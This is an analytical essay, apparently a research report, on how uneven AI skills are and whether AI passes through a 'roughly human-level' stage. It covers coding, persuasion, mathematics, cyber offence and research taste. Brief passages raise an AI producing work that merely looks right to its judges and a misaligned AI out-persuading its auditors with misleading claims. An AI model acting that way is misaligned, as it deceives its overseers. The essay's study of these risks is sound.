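There is little evidence about the whole range of AI skills. Morris and colleagues found that jaggedness fell from one Gemini model to another, but on only two tests. They also suggest that broader training data may make a model's skills more even, while reinforcement learning on specific goals makes them less even. Coey believes the gap between AI's best and worst performance is still growing, but does not measure it.

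The gap between a model's best and worst skills can grow even while its weak skills improve rapidly. Suppose a model is three standard deviations above human experts at coding, one below at puzzles and two below at judging research ideas. Its successor is five above at coding, two above at puzzles and one below at judging research ideas. Every skill has improved and puzzles are no longer a weakness, but the gap between best and worst has widened from five standard deviations to six, so the new model's skill profile is no closer to a human's than the old one's was.

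Something like this happened with the puzzle skill tested in ARC-AGI-3. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected models to keep needing many more moves than people, even in games they could finish. It instead saw something closer to an on-off pattern, in which a model that has grasped a game's rules usually plays about as efficiently as people do. A skill that develops this way may be near human level only very briefly.

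Toner concludes that safety researchers could wait for general progress to deliver a capable alignment researcher if AI improved evenly, but that otherwise they should work to improve AI's alignment research skills now, so that these are among its strengths when they need them. On Karpathy's account, this requires ways to score the work, and he thinks almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent. For writing, he suggests a panel of AI judges. Using such a panel to score alignment research would raise the same problem Filan raised with Leike, because a model trained to satisfy the judges might learn only to produce work that looks right to them.

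## The argument that AI will never be at human level across the board

If AI's skills stay uneven, an AI system may never be at human level in everything at once. Grace made this argument in 2015, in a short post for the research group AI Impacts. If skills develop at different rates, then by the time an AI has the full set of human skills, many of them will be far past human level. An AI that had the full set in 2015 would have been much better than people at arithmetic, for example. Grace thought that the term "human-level" led people to imagine a machine competing with them on an even footing, but that the first machine to match them at everything would be one they'd normally call extremely superhuman.

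The argument runs as follows:

1. AI reaches human level in different skills at different times.
2. Nothing stops a skill from improving once it reaches human level.
3. So when the last skill reaches human level, the first are far above it.
4. So no AI system is ever at human level in everything.

If "human level" means exactly equal to a person, the conclusion follows from the first two steps. But OpenAI proposed to build a *roughly* human-level researcher, and those two steps don't rule that out. If AI reached human level at every skill within the same month, it might be only slightly above human level at the first skill when it reached human level at the last. To support the word "far" in step 3, the argument needs another premise about how large the gap is compared with the leeway that "roughly" allows.

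Versions of the argument are common among people who think superintelligence would be very dangerous. *The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work, advises against thinking in terms of "human-level" AI. It says to expect weak AIs to have a "strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills" and strong AIs to fall well outside the human range. Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent* (2016) rates machines in one domain at a time, and its "par-human" level allows a machine to be better than people in some places and worse in others. The entry *relative ability* in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong advises against "human-equivalent" because the term suggests an AI that is about as good as a person at both conversation and arithmetic. The entry treats the objection that AIs won't have a humanlike balance of abilities as correct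 but tiresome, because people derail conversations by raising it when they hear "human-level".

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reach the same conclusion without assuming that AI ever acquires the last skill. They expect people to keep some advantages over even extremely capable AI for as long as the two have different architectures. AI would then go from one odd mixture of strengths and weaknesses to another, and never have a humanlike range of abilities. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's point that developers would have to make chatbots worse at some things and better at others to match a normal person.

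### Whether skills stop at human level

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, assume in Google DeepMind's plan that there is "no human ceiling". They see no fundamental obstacle that would limit AI to human-level capabilities under the current approach, so they prepare for AI that exceeds them. This assumption is a little weaker than the argument needs, because it means that skills can keep improving, not that they will. But they also note that an AI with only human skills could achieve things people can't if developers ran it at much larger scale and speed. They give AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, as an example of AI that already has a better intuitive grasp of proteins than humans do.

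The usual reason for expecting no ceiling is that human biology sets the limits on human ability. *Plenty of Room Above Us* mentions slow neurons and the size of skull that fits through a birth canal. Computers have neither limit. According to MIRI, a transistor can switch at least ten million times faster than a neuron can fire.

Noughts and crosses is an exception. As *relative ability* notes, people can learn to play it perfectly, so no machine will ever play it better. More seriously, AI may improve more slowly at skills it learns mainly by imitating people once there is nobody better to imitate. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero avoided this problem in Go by learning without any human games, but that was possible because every game has a clear winner, and research judgment has no such score. This gives some reason to expect a slowdown near human level in exactly the skills where AI is behind,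 but not in those where it is ahead.

A skill can also cross the human range slowly without stopping. MIRI says that AI took about a year to go from never beating the worst professional Go players to never losing to the best. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, asked how long AI would take to get from a normal person's level to Einstein's. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, on his blog Slate Star Codex, found her evidence convincing that in field after field, computers had taken decades to get from mediocre to genius. In the chess timeline in *relative ability*, a home computer was about level with a strong amateur in 1991, and computers always won by 2006.

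These claims are compatible, because MIRI measures from the weakest professional and Slate Star Codex measures from a mediocre player. An automated alignment researcher has to compete with professionals, so MIRI's narrower range is the relevant one. But Go is about as favourable to rapid progress as a skill can be, so a year is probably too short an estimate for most research skills.

### A simple model

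The more an AI's skill levels vary, the wider the range that "roughly human-level" has to cover. A simple model illustrates this relationship, but it is not a forecast.

Suppose a skill counts as roughly human-level if the system is within a factor k of a person, so between 1/k and k times as good. Every skill doubles in time d, and the first skill is always g doublings ahead of the last. Going from 1/k to k takes 2·log₂(k) doublings. The last skill enters the range g doublings after the first one did, so the time during which every skill is in the range is

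d × (2·log₂(k) − g)

If g is larger than 2·log₂(k), the first skill leaves before the last one enters, and the stage never occurs.

With k = 4, the range runs from a quarter of human level to four times human level, which is four doublings. If the first skill is three doublings ahead of the last (g = 3), it is at twice human level when the last reaches a quarter. One doubling later, the first is at four times human level and the last is at half, and the stage ends. If g = 6, the first skill is at 16 times human level, well above the range, when the last enters it.

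| Lead of first skill over last (g) | Doublings with every skill in range | Length if d is four months | Length if d is a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 months | 4 years |
| 2 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| 3 | 1 | 4 months | 1 year |
| 6 | none | never occurs | never occurs |

In this model, the human-level stage exists only if AI's skills are even enough, and the pace of progress then determines how long it lasts. People who picture a long stage often imagine slow progress on a single scale, which means setting g to zero. *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a scenario in which AI reaches average human intelligence in 2070 and Einstein's in 2120. During those fifty years, some people are still smarter than AI and can work with it and test it. If the fifty years covered the whole range for k = 4, each doubling would take twelve and a half years. Even at that pace, there would be no human-level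 stage if the lead were six doublings.

Smooth progress also doesn't guarantee a long human-level stage. Shah and colleagues assume that general capabilities won't jump suddenly as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. But they put no limit on how fast capabilities could grow in calendar time, because AI may speed up its own development. Each skill could pass through every level and still be near human level for only weeks.

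The division between unevenness and pace depends on measuring the lead in doublings. Some leads may instead be fixed in calendar time, for instance if developers need two years to collect data for a weak skill. With a doubling time of four months, those two years are six doublings, and the stage never occurs. With a doubling time of one year, they are two doublings, and the stage lasts two years. If leads are fixed in calendar time, then, slower progress could create a stage that would not otherwise exist.

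Real skills won't all improve at the same rate either. If a late skill catches up, as with the rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3, g would shrink, and if a leading skill improves fastest, g would grow. Many skills also have no natural unit. It's fairly clear what it means to write working code twice as fast, but much less clear what it means to have twice as much research judgment. Despite these complications, the same rule still applies, which is that the last skill has to enter the range before the first one leaves it.

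### People are uneven too

Most people aren't at human level either by the standard in the argument's last step. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that our species has blind spots. People are bad at abstract logic, have very limited working memory and quickly forget facts.

This is a good objection to demanding exact equality, but it doesn't challenge either premise. It affects how much leeway "roughly" should allow. If good researchers are often four times as fast as their colleagues at what they do best and a quarter as fast at what they do worst, it would be unfair to use a k below 4 for a machine.

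Human unevenness justifies only limited leeway, though. A system that does arithmetic a million times faster than a person and everything else at human speed has a lead of about 20 doublings in arithmetic, so k would have to be at least 1,000 for all its skills to count as roughly human. No research group has a member doing work at which she is a thousand times slower than her colleagues.

People's strengths and weaknesses also come in familiar combinations. An employer who sees that a candidate reasons well about one experiment can guess that she will do fairly well with the next. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against making the same inference about AI. Language models can beat the human average on IQ tests, but those scores are weak evidence of how well the models would handle the range of situations for which IQ is a rough guide in people. Even if a person and an AI had equally uneven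 abilities, it could therefore be much harder to tell what the AI is good at.

### Skills the job doesn't need

AI's advantage at arithmetic probably shouldn't count in favor of this argument, because human researchers have computers to do that work for them. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) says that people sometimes use "human-level" for a narrower set of abilities, such as those needed for further AI research. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* also describes AI research as a narrower task than AGI, although it expresses doubt that an AI scientist will solve the safety problem.

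This objection weakens the first premise. The full set of skills may reach human level at very different times, while the few that matter for a job reach it fairly close together. Removing a skill from the list never increases g, and it reduces g if that skill alone was the first or the last to reach human level.

Whether there is a human-level stage depends heavily on how many skills are on the list. Suppose skills' arrival times are independent of each other and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings. On average, the first of five skills will then arrive about 3.5 doublings before the last, and the first of twenty about 5.6 doublings before the last. With k = 4, which allows for four doublings, a typical list of five skills would have a human-level stage, but a typical list of twenty would not.

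There is no correct number of skills in a job. "Coding" could be one skill, or several, such as writing new programs, finding bugs and understanding somebody else's code. A game that looks like a single skill can also hide weaknesses. According to *relative ability*, a machine may play well enough to shock human masters and still make moves they can see are wrong. An evaluator who keeps splitting skills will eventually find one outside the human range, though grouping them broadly enough may leave none.

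A sensible list of skills splits a skill only where the parts matter to the work. For an alignment researcher, such a list leaves out arithmetic and folding clothes but includes coding and choosing experiments. If AI is far better than people at coding but worse at choosing experiments, any fair list will include skills at which AI is not at human level.

### Holding skills back

The claim that nothing stops a skill at human level describes the default, but developers could stop one on purpose. In the model, if they held the leading skills at four times human level until the last one entered the range, the stage would exist however large the original lead was. They could then make it last by keeping the skills within the range.

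A company can easily run a system more slowly, make fewer copies of it or disconnect it from the internet, but removing something a model has learned is much harder. Shah and colleagues say that removing a dangerous capability entirely "has so far remained elusive technically" and may damage too many useful abilities to be practical. Leaving a skill out of training might work better, but skills overlap. For example, a model that can find security flaws in an AI laboratory's software has much of what it needs to exploit them.

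Another option is to divide the work among several narrow systems, none of which has all the skills. Soares considers this idea in an imagined conversation with the researcher Eric Drexler, though he warns that he may be misrepresenting Drexler's views. Soares expects that either the separate systems would lack the core of intelligence and so be too weak to matter, or one of them would be general enough to pose the whole alignment problem by itself.

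Soares asserts this more than he argues for it, and AlphaFold shows that a narrow system can be very useful without being general. But his worry is more plausible for alignment research than for protein folding. A system that has to anticipate how a smarter AI might deceive its developers needs a broad understanding of planning, deception and AI, and it's hard to see how to keep these separate from one another.

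Developers also have little reason to hold back the skills that are furthest ahead, especially commercially valuable ones such as coding. The premise is therefore false if it means that skills *can't* stop at human level, but it seems fairly reliable as a prediction of what AI companies will do without strong outside pressure.

### Vague terms can still be useful

Researchers still use "human-level" despite this argument. Reed (2026) summarises an 80,000 Hours interview with Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution. According to the summary, Irving said that AI companies' alignment plans might work, but he thinks there is no compelling evidence that they will survive the transition "from human-level to superhuman systems". Most people understand roughly what that means. *Unsocial Intelligence*, by Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, calls the meaning of human-level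 AI "elusive and contested", but the same is true of many other terms that people want to keep using.

One of the best defences of the term "human-level" comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, who might have been expected to reject it. *Is “human-level intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "Yes, in many cases." Humans have built a technological civilisation and chimpanzees, which also use tools and communicate, haven't. If we met aliens with technology like ours, they might be better than us at poker and worse at abstract mathematics, but they would clearly be on our side of whatever threshold separates us from chimpanzees, and "human-level" can be a name for that side.

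This defence succeeds, but only for a threshold with no upper limit, so a superintelligence also counts as "human-level" in this sense. The bootstrapping plan uses the term for a stage that ends, so it matters where the upper limit is, and small disagreements about it greatly change how long the stage lasts. In the model with g = 3 and a doubling time of four months, the stage lasts three weeks if k is 3, four months if k is 4, and a year if k is 8. The word "roughly" gives no reason to prefer any of these values of k.

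Chilson and Schwitzgebel concede that if intelligence had a single overall scale, AI would have to pass the human point on it. They deny that such a scale exists, because any weighting of the different skills would be arbitrary. That is convincing for intelligence in general, but the parts of a particular job can be weighted by the time each takes. If a system's total output on that job rises continuously from below a researcher's to above it, the system must pass through one kind of human-level stage, when the two outputs are equal.

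AI Impacts considers a similar reading, in which "human-level" means competitive with a human overall, and finds it hard to define usefully. A company may pay more for a microscope than for an employee, but that doesn't make the microscope superhuman in any interesting way. Comparing output on the same job avoids this problem, but a system can match a person's output with very uneven skills. Suppose a job consists of two tasks that take a person equally long, and the system's speed relative to hers is six doublings higher on one task than on the other. The system matches her total output when it is about half as fast as she is at one task and 32 times as fast at the other. If both speeds double every four months, its output stays within a factor of four of hers for four doublings, or 16 months. It would be a roughly human-level worker by output for that whole period, although the gap between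 its skills is too large for it ever to be roughly human-level at both tasks at once.

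## Skills in which AI passed people first

By late 2026, AI companies and outside researchers had reported that AI beat skilled people at coding, persuasion and mathematics, and many people thought it was close to beating them at computer attacks too. The evidence varies a lot in quality. The persuasion studies compared AI with large groups of well-prepared experts doing the same task, but in the other areas the human baseline is often one person's estimate, or is missing.

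### Coding

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company gives to every model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI model, and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. It concludes that Claude went "from super helpful to superhuman" at this kind of work in under a year.

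The gap between Claude's 52-fold speed-up and the human fourfold one overstates Claude's lead. The size of a speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic itself advises readers not to anchor on the multiple. Speed-ups also compound, so a fourfold speed-up is two doublings and a 52-fold one is about 5.7. Measured in doublings, Claude's lead is still big, but much less than thirteenfold. Anthropic doesn't say how many people set the human mark, how far they would have got in a week, or how long Claude worked.

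Still, Anthropic gave its models and the human researcher the same task, and in eleven months the models went from slightly below the researcher's result to far above it. "Superhuman" seems fair for this task, at least compared with a person who has one working day. But the task meets all of Karpathy's conditions for a skill that is easy to train.

Human baselines are weaker for larger jobs. Jarred Sumner started Bun, a toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs, in the programming language Zig. His *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes moving it to another language, Rust, mostly with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner thought a small team of engineers would need a year to rewrite it. He decided to spend a week finding out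 whether the model could do it, and began by talking with Claude for about three hours before either wrote any code.

The new version works well enough for daily use. Sumner says that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on it since a June 17 release, and that "barely anyone noticed". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found that his copy of Claude Code contained a Bun version number higher than any the project had officially released, which supports Sumner's claim.

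No human team did the same port, however, so the year is an estimate. It comes from an Anthropic employee, since the company bought Bun in December 2025. Anthropic has a similar example from April 2026, when Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge guessed that a person would have needed four years. In the same essay, Anthropic cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up. A port is also an unusually well-specified job, because the old program shows what the new one has to do. The Bun case is good evidence that a person with AI can translate a very large program quickly, but it provides little evidence about whether AI could have designed Bun.

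Anthropic makes a more modest claim about the quality of everyday code. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026, though they don't all agree. So at about the same time, AI was far better than people at making code run fast and about as good as them at writing code that a colleague can build on. Whether AI was superhuman at "coding" depends on which of these skills the word covers.

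### Persuasion

In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that AI would achieve superhuman persuasion before superhuman general intelligence. Headlines soon declared that this had happened. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025), for example, cites an article whose title calls superhuman persuasiveness "already a reality". But researchers had mostly compared AI with ordinary crowd workers, who are not especially persuasive.

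*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much harder test. Researchers at Oxford, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions ran four preregistered experiments. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a chat with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

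The study recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues for everyone, had about eight hours of paid research time each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three returned for a second round with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed people's views, and read what the AI would have said in their place.

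| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in attitude (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters only with the AI in their own experiment. By that method, the AI led them by 6.0 points before coaching. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

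The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across all the groups, the number of factual claims predicted persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

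The same models were therefore level with coached champions when slowed down and well ahead of them at full speed. Nobody outside an experiment has a reason to slow the AI down, so "superhuman" is a fair description of the system as people would use it, but not of its arguments, which seem to be about as good as an expert's when compared message by message.

In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade participants to donate from a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants a new bonus four and a half months later, they detected no remaining effect on donations from either. The effects on attitudes had also mostly faded after about ten months, with the AI's shrinking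 from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect.

The chat software may have exaggerated the AI's lead. People could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. The researchers did this to keep out AI-written messages, but it slowed people down in a contest that depended on speed. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the canvassers presumably had most of their experience in person. A politician speaking face to face, or a friend, might do better.

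Persuasion is one of the abilities Leike wanted developers to measure separately, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could use it on the people who audit it. Their participants were almost unable to tell when they were being misled. The share of false claims in a conversation had nearly no correlation with how much participants felt the other party had made things up. An expert auditor would know more and have more time to check claims than someone in a 14-minute chat, so the result may not carry over. But it suggests that a supervisor should not rely on how convincing a fast, detailed explanation feels.

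### Mathematics

In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model had found solutions already in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation".

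In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. This time Bloom was among the mathematicians who supported the result. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported complaints that the company's academic standards were far below those of human mathematicians. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reported that the model took about 88 hours to find it.

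The largest release came on October 6, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI included a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, for about 42% of the main results.

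Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others used. OpenAI withdrew those three and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he is concerned about the proofs without a Lean version, which make up more than half of the total.

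A Lean check may also fail to cover the argument in the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code for Navier-Stokes did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If they did, no computer has checked the proof in the paper.

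People had apparently understood almost none of the released proofs when Aaronson (2026) wrote *The Mathocalypse*. One of the October manuscripts claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which would imply that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. Aaronson notes that this proof has a Lean certificate. But his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had been working towards a proof of the conjecture for as long as he had known her, told him that the paper read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics".

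OpenAI made three further claims on October 26 and published proofs for two of them. One is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis, are leading the check with Ryan Williams of MIT, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката*. OpenAI has withheld the third proof, which is 1,147 pages long and concerns Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematical foundation of particle physics, while a committee of physicists examines it.

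There is no controlled comparison with people here. The implied comparison is with every mathematician who has tried these problems and failed. That group is very strong for the Unique Games Conjecture but may be empty for some of the other problems. Several mathematicians suspect that the model made up some of the questions. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and thought only seven were relevant. OpenAI says the model also failed on thousands of problems, and Sutherland wants the company to publish those too.

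Human mathematicians regularly solve open problems, so solving one doesn't make a system superhuman. But if most of the results with Lean versions hold up and answer questions people cared about, no mathematician has matched their breadth and pace, and AI is probably superhuman at finding proofs. It is not superhuman at writing them up. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

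### Cyber offence

Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious security flaws in important software within the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a programme to find and repair such flaws. It also says that defenders' main difficulty had already shifted from finding flaws to fixing them. But it doesn't compare the number of flaws with what a human team found in the same software with the same resources.

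Sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. One of their arguments, reported in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, is that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. This shows that Mythos was less exceptional among AI models than Anthropic implied. It is weak evidence about how either model compares with people, since a very capable model may do little harm if its safeguards work or if attackers are slow to adopt it.

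Finding a flaw is a different skill from using it to break into a defended system. AI may well be superhuman at finding flaws in bulk, where speed helps a great deal and people can confirm each one. The Glasswing figure doesn't establish that AI is also superhuman at carrying out a whole attack.

### What the order shows

Anthropic calls Claude superhuman at speeding up code, but the same essay reports "large performance gaps" in Claude's judgment about which goals to choose. AI thus reached or passed expert level at persuasion, and probably at some security work, while its research judgment was still in dispute. The persuasion result is the strongest evidence because it comes from researchers outside the AI companies and the human side had every incentive to win. It also fits Altman's prediction.

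Karpathy's account, in which AI gets good at whatever a program can score, explains the coding and mathematics results better than the persuasion results. No program can easily score whether somebody has changed their mind, and Hackenburg and colleagues used prompted general-purpose commercial models. Those models beat the champions largely by making more claims per minute. AI can therefore surpass experts at a skill largely through speed, even if no developer set out to improve that skill, which makes it harder to predict which skill will be next.

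The order is less certain for the skills in which AI still seems to trail people. A skill that is easy to score is easy to train, but it is also easy to show that AI has passed people in it, so a list of skills in which AI has done so will leave out any that nobody knows how to test. AI may really be behind in research judgment, or research judgment may only be harder to measure. To find out, somebody would have to run a test like the one Hackenburg and colleagues ran with debaters: recruit some of the best researchers, pay them to win, give them the same task as the AI, and agree in advance on what counts as a better choice of experiment.

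## Research judgment and taste

Research judgment covers several skills, and AI may be much better at some of them than at others.

Research judgment includes choosing questions, predicting what will work, designing experiments, interpreting results and deciding whether to continue. "Taste" refers to the first two. Suppose an alignment team suspects that a model behaves better when it notices that it is being tested. The team first has to decide whether this question deserves the next three months more than the others on its list. It then has to predict which of several ways of detecting the behaviour is likely to work, and design an experiment that would come out differently if the suspicion were wrong. If the model misbehaves only in Portuguese, the team has to work out whether that is a clue or the result of a bug. If six weeks pass without a clear result, it has to decide whether to carry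 on.

### Slow feedback and plentiful records

These decisions differ in how soon anyone learns whether they were right. Researchers may find out the same day that a prediction about a small training experiment was wrong, while experts may still disagree years later about whether a research question was worth asking.

The machine learning conference NeurIPS measured that disagreement in 2014 and 2021 by sending the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses conference reviewers' scores to label 1,099 research proposals for soundness. Feedback like this is poor training material because a model would learn the reviewers'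 noise along with their judgment.

That is a good reason to expect the choice of questions to come late, but it doesn't apply to every part of judgment. When a paper compares two methods, developers can hide the result, have a model predict it and score the answer automatically. Leike suggests in *Alignment is not solved* that developers could probably also write training examples aimed directly at research taste. Anthropic thinks taste might be another skill that AI lacks for a time and then gains, like explaining why a joke is funny.

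### Predicting which idea will work

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether language models could pick which of two ideas from conference papers had scored higher on most of a set of benchmarks. The ideas might be two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety training. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did no better than chance. After the researchers trained it on 6,000 older pairs and let it search earlier papers, it got 77% right on 1,585 newer pairs.

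They also recruited 25 specialists in language processing to judge 45 of the pairs. A majority vote of five specialists picked the winner 48.9% of the time, against 64.4% for the trained system. This is weak evidence of superhuman taste, because the difference is only seven pairs and each specialist spent about nine minutes on a pair. The best specialist on each topic, whom the researchers identified with hindsight, came within two pairs of the system. On 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, the system got 21 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

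The gain from training also vanished when the researchers trained the model to write out its reasoning before answering. The system that worked gives a verdict with no explanation, so a team would have to take its forecasts on trust. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar benefit from training, with small tuned models forecasting at least as well as frontier models. The paper does not yet establish how much such forecasts help anyone choose ideas in practice.

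*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence on that point. The researchers collected 2,653 experiments, which had used about 172,000 hours of processing on Nvidia H100 chips, and had Claude Opus 5 predict how much each change to a model's training or operation would help. Their main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of the changes matches the actual order exactly and 0 if the two are unrelated. Across five research setups, Opus 5 averaged 0.51 without records of earlier experiments in the same setup and 0.77 with them. When it had to pick three experiments out of sixteen, the records reduced the average loss from missing the best one by 58%.

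Records from other setups helped too, though less, because the same change can help one model and hurt another. In one case, a simple statistical method that looked up similar past experiments predicted an improvement from a variant of Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training. But the setup already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Without any records, Opus 5 had predicted almost exactly how much worse it would be.

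More reasoning did little to make up for the model's lack of experience. In one setup, raising its reasoning effort from the lowest level to the highest increased the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it the records at the lowest effort increased it to 0.89. A new researcher's inexperience poses much the same problem, and an AI company that has logged thousands of experiments already has the records needed to address it.

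These were mostly modest experiments, averaging about 65 chip-hours each, and each produced a number that a program could compare with a starting point. Nobody had to decide whether what the number measured was worth improving. Wang and colleagues also compared Opus 5 with statistical methods rather than with researchers, so we can't tell from the correlation of 0.77 whether it forecasts better than a person would. But the result is good evidence that at least one part of taste improves with ordinary training data.

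### Judging proposals that nobody has run

Alignment researchers often have to compare proposals for which no such number exists. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used researchers' opinions as the standard instead. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6.

Initially, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, agreement rose to 68% on the judgments they felt strongly confident about. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals and includes only confident judgments with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that experts agree with those judgments about 77% of the time.

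Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. No other model did clearly better than chance, not even Opus 5, which had forecast training experiments well. Some of the failure looks fixable. Opus 4.6 had written each proposal in response to a question, and both people and models were told not to focus on how well the proposal answered it, but the models did anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question rose by 17 percentage points.

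TASTE could show that a model's judgment is worse than the ten researchers', but not that it is better, because a model that knew more than they did would lose marks wherever they were wrong. It is also unclear how many of these judgments have a correct answer. In recorded discussions, 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about things like how well a technique would generalise, and experiments could settle many of those. Another 21% came from researchers giving different weights to a proposal's importance, tractability and novelty, which no experiment would settle.

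### Two unpublished questions

Comparing two proposals takes minutes, whereas a research project involves weeks of decisions that build on each other. Kirgis, Narayanan, Toner and colleagues gave AI agents the longer task, using the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works on tables doesn't fit the model's assumptions.

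The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, a separate budget for processors, and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as they would conference submissions. On a scale of 1 to 6, they gave the personas paper a 2 and the data paper a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. The agents also did fairly well at coming up with ideas. The original authors found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ones.

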